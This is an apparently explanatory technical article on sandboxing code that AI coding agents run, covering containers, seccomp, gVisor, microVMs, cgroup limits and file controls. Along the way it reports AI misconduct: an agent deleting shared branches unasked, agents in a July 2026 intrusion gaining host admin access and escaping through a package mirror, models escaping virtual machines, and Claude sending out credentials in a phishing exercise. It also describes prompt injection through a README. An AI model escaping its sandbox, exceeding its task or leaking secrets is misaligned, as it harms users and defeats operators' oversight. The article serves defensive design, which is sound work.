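# Sandboxing the code that AI agents run: limits inside the sandbox and controls on the services around it

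## Why code run by AI agents needs a sandbox, and what a container leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading their results. Programmers use agents to write software, fix bugs and run experiments, and the agents run a lot of code that no person has read. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an execution environment with enforced limits on what the code in it can reach and use. Agent developers have mostly adopted isolation tools that existed before agents did. The limits inside the sandbox do little to protect the services around it, which supply the agent's packages, passwords and next job.

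### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any program the model can call, which in coding mostly means the command line. The model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, passes its commands to a computer and returns the output.

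*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

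Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a Python project. The agent has to read the code, install the packages the project depends on, run the tests and return a patch, which is a file of proposed changes. It might start by running the tests to see which ones fail. If the output shows that a package is missing, the agent installs it and runs the tests again. If a different test then fails, the agent opens the relevant file, edits it and reruns the tests. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence for a one-line request to fix a bug, except that the agent also corrects a style error before the last test run.

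Nobody could have reviewed that list of commands beforehand, because each command depends on the output of the one before. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes. Reading a command also doesn't show all the code it will run. An instruction to run the tests is one short line, but it executes the project's test files, including anything the agent has just added to them, and parts of every installed package, most of which strangers wrote.

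### Three sources of risk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the dangers by source. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine.

The first source is user misuse, where a person maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful. For example, a user might tell the agent to run a destructive command that they do not understand.

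Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

External attackers are the third source. They can attack the software that runs the agent, or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. For example, the README of a public code project can carry such instructions into the model's prompt even when the connector that fetched the file has passed a malware check.

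It is unclear whether more capable models reduce the total risk. Anthropic reports that they make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

In the test-repair job, a careless request, an overeager fix and a poisoned package all result in a command that runs with whatever access the agent has. This is the main argument for limiting the environment. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing in the sandbox can leak it, whatever the cause. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar position from the study of operating systems. In their analogy, the model is the user, an untrusted actor whose requests the system must check. They studied general-purpose assistants and excluded coding agents on the grounds that these run in more tightly controlled environments, but coding agents use the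 same loop, and the analogy seems to apply to them too.

### Why approval prompts are weak protection

The obvious alternative to a sandbox is to have a person approve the agent's actions. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

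Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported alongside the newer figure. It paid 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real developers, who may therefore refuse more often, but this doesn't readily explain the decline over a session. Users do scrutinize some of what the agent shows them. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single permission. A person can judge a plan,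 but mostly can't judge one more shell command after dozens of others.

Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Other users write standing rules that approve any command starting with the Python interpreter. Anthropic regards this as practically the same as approving every command, because a Python program can do anything the shell can.

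Anthropic's alternative to user approval is a second model that reviews each action, which the company announced in August 2026 as the default on several of its plans. In the experiment with the paid testers, this automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did slightly worse in an earlier, small test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, where Anthropic found that it let 17% through. The company does not claim that the check catches every dangerous action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

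Approval of either kind works poorly when the user unknowingly passes on a harmful instruction. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to start Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine setup work but included a step that sent credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for finds no mismatch, because the user typed the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this, through a network rule that blocks the transfer regardless of intent and a file boundary that keeps the agent from reading the credentials.

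Since October 2025 Claude Code has offered an operating-system sandbox, which Anthropic introduced as a first step against careless approvals. Inside it the agent can write to the project folder and run commands without asking, while the operating system blocks changes elsewhere and a proxy outside the sandbox controls network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This is mainly evidence of convenience, since the figure does not measure how many attacks were prevented. Fewer prompts also help safety indirectly, because people have a better chance of reading each one. The direct protection comes from the sandbox's restrictions, which must cover both files and the network, because code with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and code with unrestricted file access can tamper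 with the network restrictions.

### What a container is

Much of the code that agents run on servers runs in containers, which provide weaker isolation than the name suggests. On an ordinary Linux machine, processes (running programs) can see one another, read many of the same files and use the same network connections. They all depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files and processes. To open a file or a connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request that the kernel carries out or refuses.

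A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine. The kernel produces that view with namespaces. According to Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated instance of it. Other members of the namespace see any changes, and processes outside do not. Linux has eight types, and four of them do most of the work in the test-repair job:

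- A mount namespace gives the container its own file tree. The tests can find the project folder there but not the files of another customer, provided that the operator has not mounted those too.
- A PID namespace gives it its own process numbers, so the test program cannot see the processes of the job next door.
- A network namespace gives it its own network devices and ports. If the operator connects none of them to the outside, the code has no route out.
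- A user namespace gives it its own user IDs. A process can then be administrator inside the container, which some package installers expect, and an ordinary user outside it.

The remaining types cover the hostname, the clocks, message queues between processes and the container's view of its control groups.

Namespaces restrict what processes see but don't limit the resources they use, so a test stuck in an endless loop could still starve every other job on the machine. The kernel limits resource use through control groups, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* defines as a mechanism to organise processes in a hierarchy and distribute system resources along it. The operator puts all of a container's processes into one group and caps the group's memory or processor time.

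None of this gives the container its own kernel. The agent's tests, the neighbouring jobs and the host's software all make system calls to the same kernel. The kernel separates them only through the records it keeps and the rules it applies, and code that gains control of the kernel can bypass both.

Attackers have used container escapes in practice, as two cases from 2026 show. In July, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) described a flaw in the kernel's networking code that let a user inside a container break out and become administrator of the host, despite an additional layer of access control. OSG (2026) told its security contacts that by late August the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. In June, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability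 in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that attackers were escaping from containers through a flaw in control groups, one of the mechanisms that containers are built on. Kernel developers had released the fix in 2022, so the victims were machines that had gone four years without it.

Patching closes such holes one at a time, and temporary workarounds can disrupt other software. Until customers could install the corrected kernel, Red Hat suggested that they stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces, but this setting also breaks some kinds of container and certain application sandboxes. These flaws also matter more for agents than for most software, because the attacker in Red Hat's bulletin must be able to run code inside the container. On a web server, an attacker has to break in first to do that. An agent's sandbox exists to run code that no one has read, so it meets this condition from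 the first command. Operators who want stronger isolation than a shared kernel can offer put another boundary in front of it, such as a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

### The system around the sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox would need connections to other systems to be of any use. Starting from the sandbox and working outwards, the parts are these:

- The sandbox holds a copy of the project and runs every command that the agent issues.
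- The host is the machine that the sandbox runs on, often together with many others.
- The egress proxy is the program through which all outbound traffic must pass, and it allows or refuses each request.
- The package mirror keeps copies of public software packages inside the operator's network, so the agent can install what the tests need without contacting the public registry.
- The credential service issues, stores and revokes tokens, keys and passwords, such as the token that opens a private code repository.
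- The scheduler decides when the job runs and on which machine.
- The orchestrator creates the sandbox, tracks the job, retries it after a failure and deletes the sandbox at the end.

The credential service, the scheduler and the orchestrator together form the control plane, which manages the machines and jobs. The harness can sit inside the sandbox or outside it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose first version kept the harness, the session log, the agent's code and credentials in one container. An attacker who obtained those credentials could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Such credentials are worth more to an intruder than any one container because they still work after the container is gone. Anthropic moved the harness out and put the credentials where the agent's code cannot reach them. If a container crashes now, the harness reports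 the failure to the model, and the system can build a new container from a standard recipe.

OpenAI's model-testing environment had a similar layout before July 2026. Each run had its own container, a separate layer controlled the network boundary, and agents installed packages through internal mirrors instead of the public registries. In the intrusion that reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the agents got out to the internet mainly through one of those mirrors.

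At Anthropic, too, the failure was in a component around the sandbox. The company found the standard isolation tools in its products dependable, but a proxy its own engineers had written let data out through an approved address. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. This is one company's experience, but a plausible explanation is that well-resourced attackers had been testing the standard tools for years before agents existed, while few people outside the company had ever tested the proxy.

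For the test-repair job, the sandbox needs only the project's files, a source of packages and enough processor time to run the tests. It doesn't need a connection to the model, because the harness runs outside it. Only the patch has to leave the sandbox at the end.

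## Limits on system calls, processor time and memory

If one of the tests in the repair job opens a configuration file, it does so by making a system call. The type of sandbox determines which program receives that call, and therefore which program's bugs an attacker could exploit by making it.

When a test opens a file in a plain container, the host's kernel receives the system call directly. The kernel looks up the name in the container's own file tree, checks that the container's user may read the file, and returns a handle that the test uses to read it. This is about as fast as running without a container, and almost any Linux program works. But code in the container can also try obscure system calls that no test suite needs, and a bug in any of them could let the code escape the container.

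### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Linux can limit a program's system calls with seccomp, a filter that the kernel runs before each call. The filter checks the call's identifying number and arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or ends the process. *Firecracker* (2020), by Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon, describes seccomp as the most important security boundary in a Linux container.

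The filter would let the test open its configuration file, because practically every program has to open files. It could not permit one file and refuse another, because it receives only the address of the file's name in the program's memory. A separate supervising process can read the name at that address, but another thread may change it before the kernel reads it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) avoids this race by handling file paths with a different kernel mechanism.

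Every call that passes the filter still reaches the shared kernel, so the protection depends on how many calls the operator can block without breaking the program. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of a catch-all call for controlling devices. The test-repair sandbox has to run a package installer, perhaps a compiler, and whatever the project's tests call, so its list of allowed calls will be closer to Ubuntu's. Blocking the rest is still worthwhile, because research cited by Agache and colleagues found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which suggests that rarely used calls carry more than their share of the risk.

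A system-call filter adds almost no overhead at start-up and little afterwards. Its main drawback is that it breaks some programs. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* argues that a filter has to fit one workload to be of much use, because a filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. This is a serious problem for agents, because their operators don't know in advance which programs the model will run.

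### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and reimplements the Linux system calls from scratch in Go, a language that rules out the most common kind of memory error. gVisor intercepts each call from the sandbox and hands it to the Sentry. If the test asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own table and the host's kernel does no work on the request at all.

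According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry may not open files on the host unless the operator enables a mode that permits it. To open the configuration file, the Sentry sends a request to a companion process, the Gofer, which opens the file and returns a handle for the Sentry to read from. The Sentry never passes the program's own system call to the host, even when it has to make a similar call to answer it.

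An attacker can still target the Sentry, the Gofer and the small set of host calls that the Sentry may make. A seccomp filter restricts the Sentry to those calls. gVisor (2024) describes the filter as the second layer of defence, after the Sentry. The filter can be strict because it applies to one known program rather than to whatever the agent runs. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code.

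How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for calculation or for reading and writing memory that is already set up, because the processor runs those instructions directly. System calls, small file operations and network traffic are slower. gVisor (2021) published measurements from the Chinese payments company Ant, where intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. But the same post put the overall overhead below 1% for 70% of Ant's applications and below 3% for another 25%.

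Ant had tuned its systems for gVisor, and a test suite that opens thousands of small files could perform worse. The guide's charts are a poor basis for estimating performance. When Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, asked about the disk figures, Zach Koopmans replied that the charts were about six years old and predated gVisor's current, much faster method of intercepting system calls.

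gVisor's other drawback is limited compatibility. A program cannot use a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor therefore supports fewer programs than ordinary Docker containers do. A test that fails because of a missing system call can look like a bug in the project, so an agent might waste many steps on it.

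### MicroVMs: a separate kernel behind virtual hardware

A virtual machine gives the sandbox its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel handles the test's call to open the configuration file, so the host's kernel never receives that call. The host is involved only when the guest kernel needs data from its virtual disk. The guest kernel then requests a numbered block, and the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates the hardware, fetches that block from a file.

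Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start and use a lot of memory. Agache and colleagues built Firecracker to run small virtual machines, called microVMs, for Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short pieces of code for hundreds of thousands of customers. They assume that an attacker already controls the guest kernel. The attacker can then target Firecracker itself and KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

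Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the monitor it replaced, has more than 1.4 million. Firecracker emulates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker with a seccomp filter that permits 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. An attacker who took over the monitor would still have to get past the jailer.

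Kata Containers applies the same idea to ordinary container tools. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) describes how Kata starts a virtual machine with its own kernel, where a small management process sets up the containers. Kata shares a file system between host and guest. Firecracker's designers chose to offer the guest only a virtual disk instead, because file systems are large and complex.

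In figures from 2020, Firecracker added little memory overhead but slowed disk and network access. Each microVM needed about 3 MB of memory beyond what its guest could use, compared with about 131 MB under QEMU. It handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second, while the bare machine could handle more than 340,000. Network throughput was about 15 gigabits a second instead of 44. Amazon expected to improve the disk performance. For the test-repair job, slow disk reads could lengthen a large package installation, but the network throughput is far more than the job needs.

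The only programs Amazon found that would not run in a microVM were those that need special hardware. However, the host must provide hardware support for virtualization, which a rented cloud machine may not offer. gVisor's default mode doesn't need this support, so it can run inside an existing virtual machine.

Sources disagree on whether a microVM is safer than gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* rates gVisor's isolation as weaker because it relies on the host's operating system. According to gVisor's documentation, a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it, and code that imitates devices can be more complicated than a simple system call. This is a fair point about virtual machines in general, but it applies less to Firecracker, whose designers removed nearly all of the devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents an agent sandbox that uses Firecracker for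 its hardware isolation, its small number of devices, and a start fast enough to give every job its own machine.

Neither design prevents side-channel attacks, in which code infers a neighbour's secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share. gVisor relies on the host to defend against them. Amazon switched off the processor feature that lets two threads share a core, and it avoids sharing memory and files between customers.

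### Start-up times

Published start-up times differ, even on which boundary is fastest. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) presents Edera, a competing product, and compares it with several of these boundaries. The table lists that paper's results and those from the other two papers, in milliseconds.

| Boundary | Agache and colleagues | *Goldilocks Isolation* | Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap (desktop sandbox) | – | – | about 30 |
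| Docker container | – | 570 | about 300 |
| gVisor | – | 680 | about 200 |
| Firecracker | under 125 | 2,400 | about 100 |
| Kata Containers | – | 1,900 | – |

Much of the difference between the papers' figures for Firecracker may come from what each paper measured. Agache and colleagues timed Firecracker until the guest kernel started its first program, and they used a stripped-down kernel with no network connection. The standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same set-up. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Docker and their own tool, so their figures for other tools are best treated as approximate.

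The choice hardly matters for a whole agent run. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 software-repair tasks by coding agents, with a median duration of 8.1 minutes. Even 2.4 seconds is only half a percent of that. Preparing the container and starting the agent's software took 31–48% of the time, mainly because the container tool had to adjust file ownership across images of several gigabytes. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading packages and datasets, and saves time by starting from snapshots that already hold them in memory.

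Startup time matters more if the operator creates a new sandbox for every command. An agent can issue dozens of commands a minute, so a few hundred milliseconds for each one soon adds up to a noticeable delay. For Lambda, Amazon avoids this delay by keeping a few microVMs running in reserve. If each takes 125 milliseconds to start, one spare is enough for every eight new machines needed each second.

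### Sandboxes on a developer's own computer

Agents that run on a laptop mostly use lighter tools. On Linux, Bubblewrap starts a program inside new namespaces that contain only the folders and connections the caller has chosen, and it can add a seccomp filter. On macOS, Seatbelt has the kernel check the program's operations against a policy the caller supplies, without building a separate view of the machine. In the test-repair job, the kernel would check the request for the configuration file against that policy and then open the file as usual.

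Both tools leave the program running on the host's kernel, so Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, classes them with containers, but cautions that Seatbelt is hard to compare with a microVM because the answer depends on the attack. A correct policy is as good as a virtual machine against an agent that deletes the wrong folder, but much weaker against code that exploits a kernel bug. Wang and Zheng describe a similar limit in their own tool, Sandlock, which combines seccomp with Landlock, a Linux mechanism for restricting file and network access. Sandlock adds only about 5 milliseconds to each command and needs no administrator rights, but they recommend a microVM wherever hostile customers share a machine.

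According to Prasakis, none of the native sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build uses a separate kernel. In his survey, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He had only 80 respondents, mostly from his own professional and university circles, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

Stronger isolation is available on a desktop. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent its own microVM. Because the virtual machine protects the host without relying on limits to the agent's privileges, the agent can become administrator inside it and start its own containers. The agent can therefore carry out some installation steps that it may legitimately need but that lighter tools have to refuse.

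WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, is another option for small tools with one well-defined job, such as converting a date or checking a data file. A program compiled to it can use only its own memory and the functions that its host supplies, so it has no system calls unless the host provides substitutes. WebAssembly is less suited to a shell, which mainly starts other programs. In the test-repair job, those would include Python, a version-control tool and packages that contain compiled Linux code. Most would need recompiling, and some would need rewriting. For Lambda, Amazon rejected similar isolation based on the Java and JavaScript runtimes because customers had to be able to run any Linux program.

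### Limits on processor time, memory, processes, disk and duration

None of these boundaries stops a program from using too many of the machine's resources through permitted calls. gVisor, for example, relies on the host's control groups to limit resource use. A control group's settings are short text values, and the kernel responds differently depending on which limit the group reaches.

The processor setting is a pair of numbers, such as "200000 100000", which allows the group 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time. That equals two cores' worth of time, but the group may spread it over more cores. If a test runner starts eight busy threads, they can use up the allowance in 25 milliseconds and then wait 75 milliseconds for the next period. Nothing crashes, but a test that checks its own speed may fail.

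Memory has two limits. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. At the hard limit, it kills a process if it cannot reclaim enough. The soft limit can be worse for an agent, because a stalled test doesn't return the error that a killed one would. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested an implementation of Zheng and colleagues' controller and found that tools practically stalled at the soft limit, so a batch of scientific tasks took 293 minutes. However, *TenonAgent* presents a rival design, and Zheng and colleagues had reported better results for their controller, with delays 29% lower for high-priority work in a preliminary test.

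Choosing the hard limit is difficult because agents use memory in short bursts. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent's own software used about 185 MB, and that test runs and installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. The most extreme task averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. Agents tend to rerun failing tests, up to 56 times in a row in one case, and memory left over from earlier attempts can accumulate, so a limit that is ample for the first attempt may be too low for later ones.

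A cap on the number of processes guards against code that keeps starting copies of itself. When a control group reaches its cap, the kernel refuses to create another process and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, a counter records the failure. Once a disk quota is reached, further writes fail with a "no space left" error. Control groups have no setting for a real-time deadline, so a timer outside the sandbox has to enforce it. The deadline is needed because a program that only waits uses no processor time and could otherwise occupy the sandbox indefinitely. When time runs out, a single write to the group's `cgroup.kill` file ends every process in the group, including any still being created.

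These values would be reasonable for the test-repair job. The processor, memory and duration settings follow from the measurements above, and the rest are estimates to adjust after a few real runs.

| Limit | Value | What happens when the job reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 200,000 µs per 100,000 µs | Processes wait for the next period |
| Memory | 4 GB hard limit, no soft limit | The kernel kills the test run |
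| Processes and threads | 512 | New ones fail to start |
| Disk space for new files | 10 GB | Writes fail |
| One command | 10 minutes | The harness ends it and reports a timeout |
| Whole run | 30 minutes | The orchestrator ends the run and deletes the sandbox |

Four gigabytes just covers the heaviest task that Zheng and colleagues measured, and 30 minutes is nearly three times the average for the slower of their two models. Each command should have its own child group, with the setting that makes the kernel kill the whole group together. Otherwise the kernel might kill one worker process and leave the rest of the test run waiting for it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a kill could destroy everything the agent had learned, because the agent's software ran inside the container. Here the harness runs outside, so it can report to the model that the tests ran out of memory, and the model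 can try running fewer of them at once.

The limits that protect other customers from a microVM must be enforced on the host, because an agent with administrator rights inside the microVM can change any setting there. Agache and colleagues built limits on disk and network traffic into Firecracker because they did not trust the guest to limit its own traffic. The host also fixes the number of virtual cores, the memory and the size of the virtual disk. A flood of new processes then exhausts only the guest kernel, which the orchestrator would delete anyway.

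An operator does not have to set aside 4 GB for every job. Amazon has promised its microVMs, in total, up to ten times the resources of the machine they run on, on the assumption that unrelated customers rarely reach peak use together. But copies of the same agent working on the same project may all start their tests at the same moment. Limits on a single sandbox can't prevent this, so the scheduler also needs to limit how many jobs run at once.

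### Three designs at one company

Anthropic uses three of these boundaries in different products. On its chat website, code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Claude Code uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, which is for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only a settings folder and the folders the user has shared.

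Anthropic chose how to sandbox each product largely by how well its users could supervise the agent. Developers can usually judge a shell command, so Claude Code may ask them for permission to run one outside its sandbox. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, and a malicious instruction or a tired user can lead it to make an exception. Cowork is meant for office workers, most of whom can't judge shell commands, so its boundary is always on.

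The virtual machine caused two problems that the lighter designs avoid. Cowork's first version ran both the agent loop and the code execution inside it, so when the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop out and kept the code execution in, which it says changed the security very little. The security software that companies install on their computers also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. This problem is only partly solved, and for now administrators have to export event logs and read them afterwards.

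Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if the agent became administrator inside the guest. The other four might not, so Anthropic keeps them simple. Anthropic found the standard tools gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software dependable, unlike its own proxy.

### OpenAI's requirement, and patching

Since the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI has required high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which restrict access to the host and its surroundings. The earlier container boundary failed during the intrusion on 9 July, when two agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machine that hosted their test sandbox.

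A stronger boundary around each run would have made that step harder, but it would not have closed the route through the package mirror, which the agents were supposed to be able to reach. OpenAI therefore combined the requirement with two independent layers of network control and with restrictions on the supporting services. gVisor's documentation makes the same general point, that an attacker does not need to break out of a container if a service they can reach from it is itself open to attack.

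Cyber-capable models have escaped even from virtual machines in tests during 2026, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026). The article recommends virtual machine software with as little exposed code as possible, and fast patching. A monitor like Firecracker's fits the first recommendation better than one that imitates dozens of devices a test suite will never use. An operator can also remove the network card from any sandbox that does not need it.

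Fast patching depends on replacing machines without disrupting the work. To patch its Lambda hosts, Amazon shuts them down, starts new ones from a corrected image, and checks that the change has reached every machine. Lambda sandboxes run for at most 12 hours, so old hosts empty quickly. With a 30-minute deadline on each job, the operator of the test-repair service could stop sending jobs to a vulnerable host and replace it within half an hour.

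## Limits on files

A test that the agent runs can open a configuration file only if the file exists in the sandbox's file tree and the sandbox's rules let the test read it. The operator sets the file tree and the rules before the agent starts. Both reads and writes matter, since code may leak what it reads and a program outside the sandbox may later run what the agent wrote.

### Building the file tree

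The bottom of the tree is a read-only base image, which holds the operating system's programs and, for the test-repair job, Python, Git and a compiler. Many runs can share one copy because none of them can change it.

Package installers write to system folders, so the operator puts an empty writable layer on top of those folders. On Linux, a file system called OverlayFS merges the layer and the folders into a single view. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, notes that changes made in the merged view affect only the writable layer. If the agent edits a system file, the kernel first copies it into that layer. If the agent deletes one, the kernel adds a marker that hides the original. When the orchestrator deletes the sandbox, the layer disappears, along with every package the agent installed and every change it made to system files.

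The operator then adds the workspace, usually with a bind mount, which makes an existing folder appear at a second place in the directory tree. Both places lead to the same files, so an edit inside the sandbox also changes the project outside it.

Home directories should stay out of the sandbox because they hold login keys, cloud credentials and browser sessions. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products and concluded that a microVM with cloud credentials mounted inside offers little more protection than a container.

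The container runtime's socket should also be kept out of the sandbox. Programs use this special file to send requests to the service that creates containers on the host. That service can usually open any file on the host, so code that can reach the socket can use the service to open those files. Agents have a legitimate use for the socket, because many projects start a database in a container for their tests. Docker solves this by running a separate container service inside each agent's microVM, with no path to the one on the host.

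### Landlock

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. The process gives the kernel a set of rules, each naming a folder and the actions allowed in that folder and its subfolders. The kernel refuses those actions everywhere else. The rules apply to every program that the process starts afterwards, and a program can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

In the test-repair job, a launcher could allow access to only the system folders, the workspace and a temporary folder, then start the agent's shell. Even if the operator mounted a home directory by mistake, a test that tried to open a file there would get an error.

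Landlock rules can grant access but can't take away access that another rule grants. A rule that grants access to the workspace therefore also covers the Git hooks inside it, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. To protect the hooks, the operator has to list the permitted subfolders one by one or put a read-only mount over the hooks. Writing to a file and truncating it (cutting it short) are separate rights, so a process that isn't allowed to write to a file might still be able to empty it. Salaün recommends granting both rights or neither.

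Landlock's restrictions don't apply to files the process opened before it applied the rules, so the launcher should close any files the process shouldn't inherit. Landlock also can't yet block some operations, such as changing a file's permissions or looking up its size. Versions of Landlock before the ninth can't stop a process from connecting to a socket file. Salaün recommends that programs drop any rule the kernel doesn't support and carry on. That makes sense for a desktop program that would otherwise have no protection, but a service that runs code nobody has read should probably refuse to start.

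### Sharing the project folder

Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Another option is to give the agent its own copy of the folder.

| Mode | Suitable for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reference material | The agent can leak anything it reads |
| Read-write without deletion | A user's documents | The agent can overwrite a file's contents |
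| Read-write | A project that the user watches the agent edit | The agent can change or delete anything, including files that host programs run |
| Private copy | Unattended work on code | The agent can leak the source, and someone may merge a bad change |

The mode without deletion guards against an agent that deletes too much while cleaning up, but it suits documents better than code. Landlock, for example, treats renaming a file as removing it from its old location. Git saves many of its files by writing a new version and renaming it over the old one, so it would fail under a rule that blocks removal.

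In Docker's clone mode, for example, the agent edits a private copy of the developer's repository inside the microVM. Docker mounts the original read-only, but the agent can still read the whole project folder, including files that Git doesn't track, such as the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords. Docker therefore advises keeping secrets out of the folder. The test-repair service can go further and supply only the files that Git tracks.

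### Symbolic and hard links

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets the other file. Suppose the harness allows reads only under `/work` and enforces this by checking how each path begins. The path `/work/config` passes, even if `config` is a link to a file in someone's home directory. The harness has to resolve all links before checking the path. Anthropic lists symbolic links as a pitfall in designing Cowork's mounts.

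Code in the sandbox might still replace the link after the check but before the program opens the file, the same kind of race that affects seccomp supervisors. Enforcement in the kernel is safer. If the home directory isn't in the sandbox's file tree, the link doesn't resolve. Landlock applies its rules to the file that the program is opening.

A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it has no target path to resolve. Docker warns that if a workspace mounted read-write contains a hard link to a file outside it, the agent can change that file despite Docker's path rules. In clone mode, the read-only mount prevents this.

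Links can also make programs outside the sandbox open the wrong file. If the orchestrator collects a results file by name and the agent has replaced that file with a link, the orchestrator follows the link in its own file tree, where the home directories do exist. The orchestrator should accept only regular files.

### Which limits would have stopped the phishing exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, taken from an Amazon cloud credentials file in the employee's home directory. Either blocking reads of that file or blocking network access to the outside address would have prevented the leak.

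Claude Code's default settings don't guarantee either. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including any credential files the user hasn't blocked. (In their comparison, Cohen and Fogel wrongly state that Claude Code limits reads to the project folder.) The network default is stricter, because the list of permitted domains starts empty. But a new domain normally triggers a prompt, and an employee who has just pasted in the instructions may well approve it. A stricter setting blocks unlisted domains without a prompt.

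Blocking the file only for shell commands isn't enough either, because Claude's built-in file reader runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. The user should block the file in those rules, which Claude Code also applies to sandboxed commands, or run all of Claude Code in a container without the home directory.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats network limits and a ban on writes outside the workspace as mandatory, but only recommends blocking reads outside it. The network limit alone would have stopped this transfer. But relying on it alone would be unwise, because data can also leave through an approved address, as happened with Anthropic's proxy.

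### Files that programs outside the sandbox later run

A file written in the sandbox is untrusted input to any program outside the sandbox that later reads or runs it. Developers' tools routinely run project files. An editor may start tasks when someone opens a folder, and its Python extension may run the project's own copy of Python to check its version. These tools usually run with the developer's full access.

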